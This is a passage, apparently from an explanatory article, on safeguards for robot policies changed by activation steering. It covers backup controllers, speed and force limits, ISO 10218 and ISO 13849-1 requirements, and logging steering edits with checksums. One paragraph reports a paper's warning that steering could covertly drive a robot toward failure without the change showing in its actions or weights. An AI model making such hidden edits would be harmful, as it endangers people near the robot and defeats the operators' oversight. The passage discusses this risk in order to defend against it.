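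A backup controller, a simple conventional program that takes over from the policy, can handle such cases better. For example, it can lower the load onto a surface known to be clear. It has to take over while recovery is still possible. An alarm based on activations could trigger the handover early, but such alarms miss some failures, so measured positions, speeds and forces should be able to trigger it too.

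| Safeguard | What it can do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and force limits | make impacts less severe | a slow spill, or contact with a sharp or hot object |
| Safety filter on actions | block commands that would break a defined limit | hazards that its sensors or model leave out |
| Backup controller | bring the robot to a chosen safe state | situations it can no longer recover from |
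| Emergency stop | end movement quickly | a falling load or a trapped person |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers many of these functions, including monitoring speed, limiting stopping time and distance, keeping a distance from people and limiting contact force. Hartmann and colleagues report that safety functions must reach "performance level d" for an arm that weighs more than 10 kg, can push with more than 50 N or can move faster than 250 mm per second. Under the related standard ISO 13849-1, level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years on one robot. Engineers can instead calculate failure rates for simple, redundant hardware, but this is much harder for an edit to a network with billions of parameters.

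The ISO standard excludes household robots, places open to the public, and dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. Under the standard, a company can validate a complete application as safe for working alongside people, but not a robot by itself. The application includes the task program and the objects the robot handles, so a steering edit that changes the robot's movements would probably require a new risk assessment. The United States adopted the new edition in a national standard, which was published on October 29, 2025, according to ANSI, the American standards institute.

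### Keeping a record of steering

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* warns that a steered policy may be hard to distinguish from an unmodified one by its actions alone. The same method could steer a robot towards failure, and checking the weights would not reveal the change. The paper recommends recording the applied edits in the policy's specification and monitoring the robot's outputs.

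A useful record of steering would include the edit, its layer and strength, when it was active, and the policy's observations, instructions and starting noise. Investigators could then rerun a flow-matching policy on the moments before an accident, with and without the edit, to see whether the edit changed the planned movement.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new edition of ISO 10218 calls for ways to verify the settings of safety functions, such as checksums, which are short codes that change if someone alters the data. Operators could apply the same check to steering files and refuse to start the robot if the file doesn't match the tested version. Because software could still change the edit after loading it, the log should record what the network actually received.
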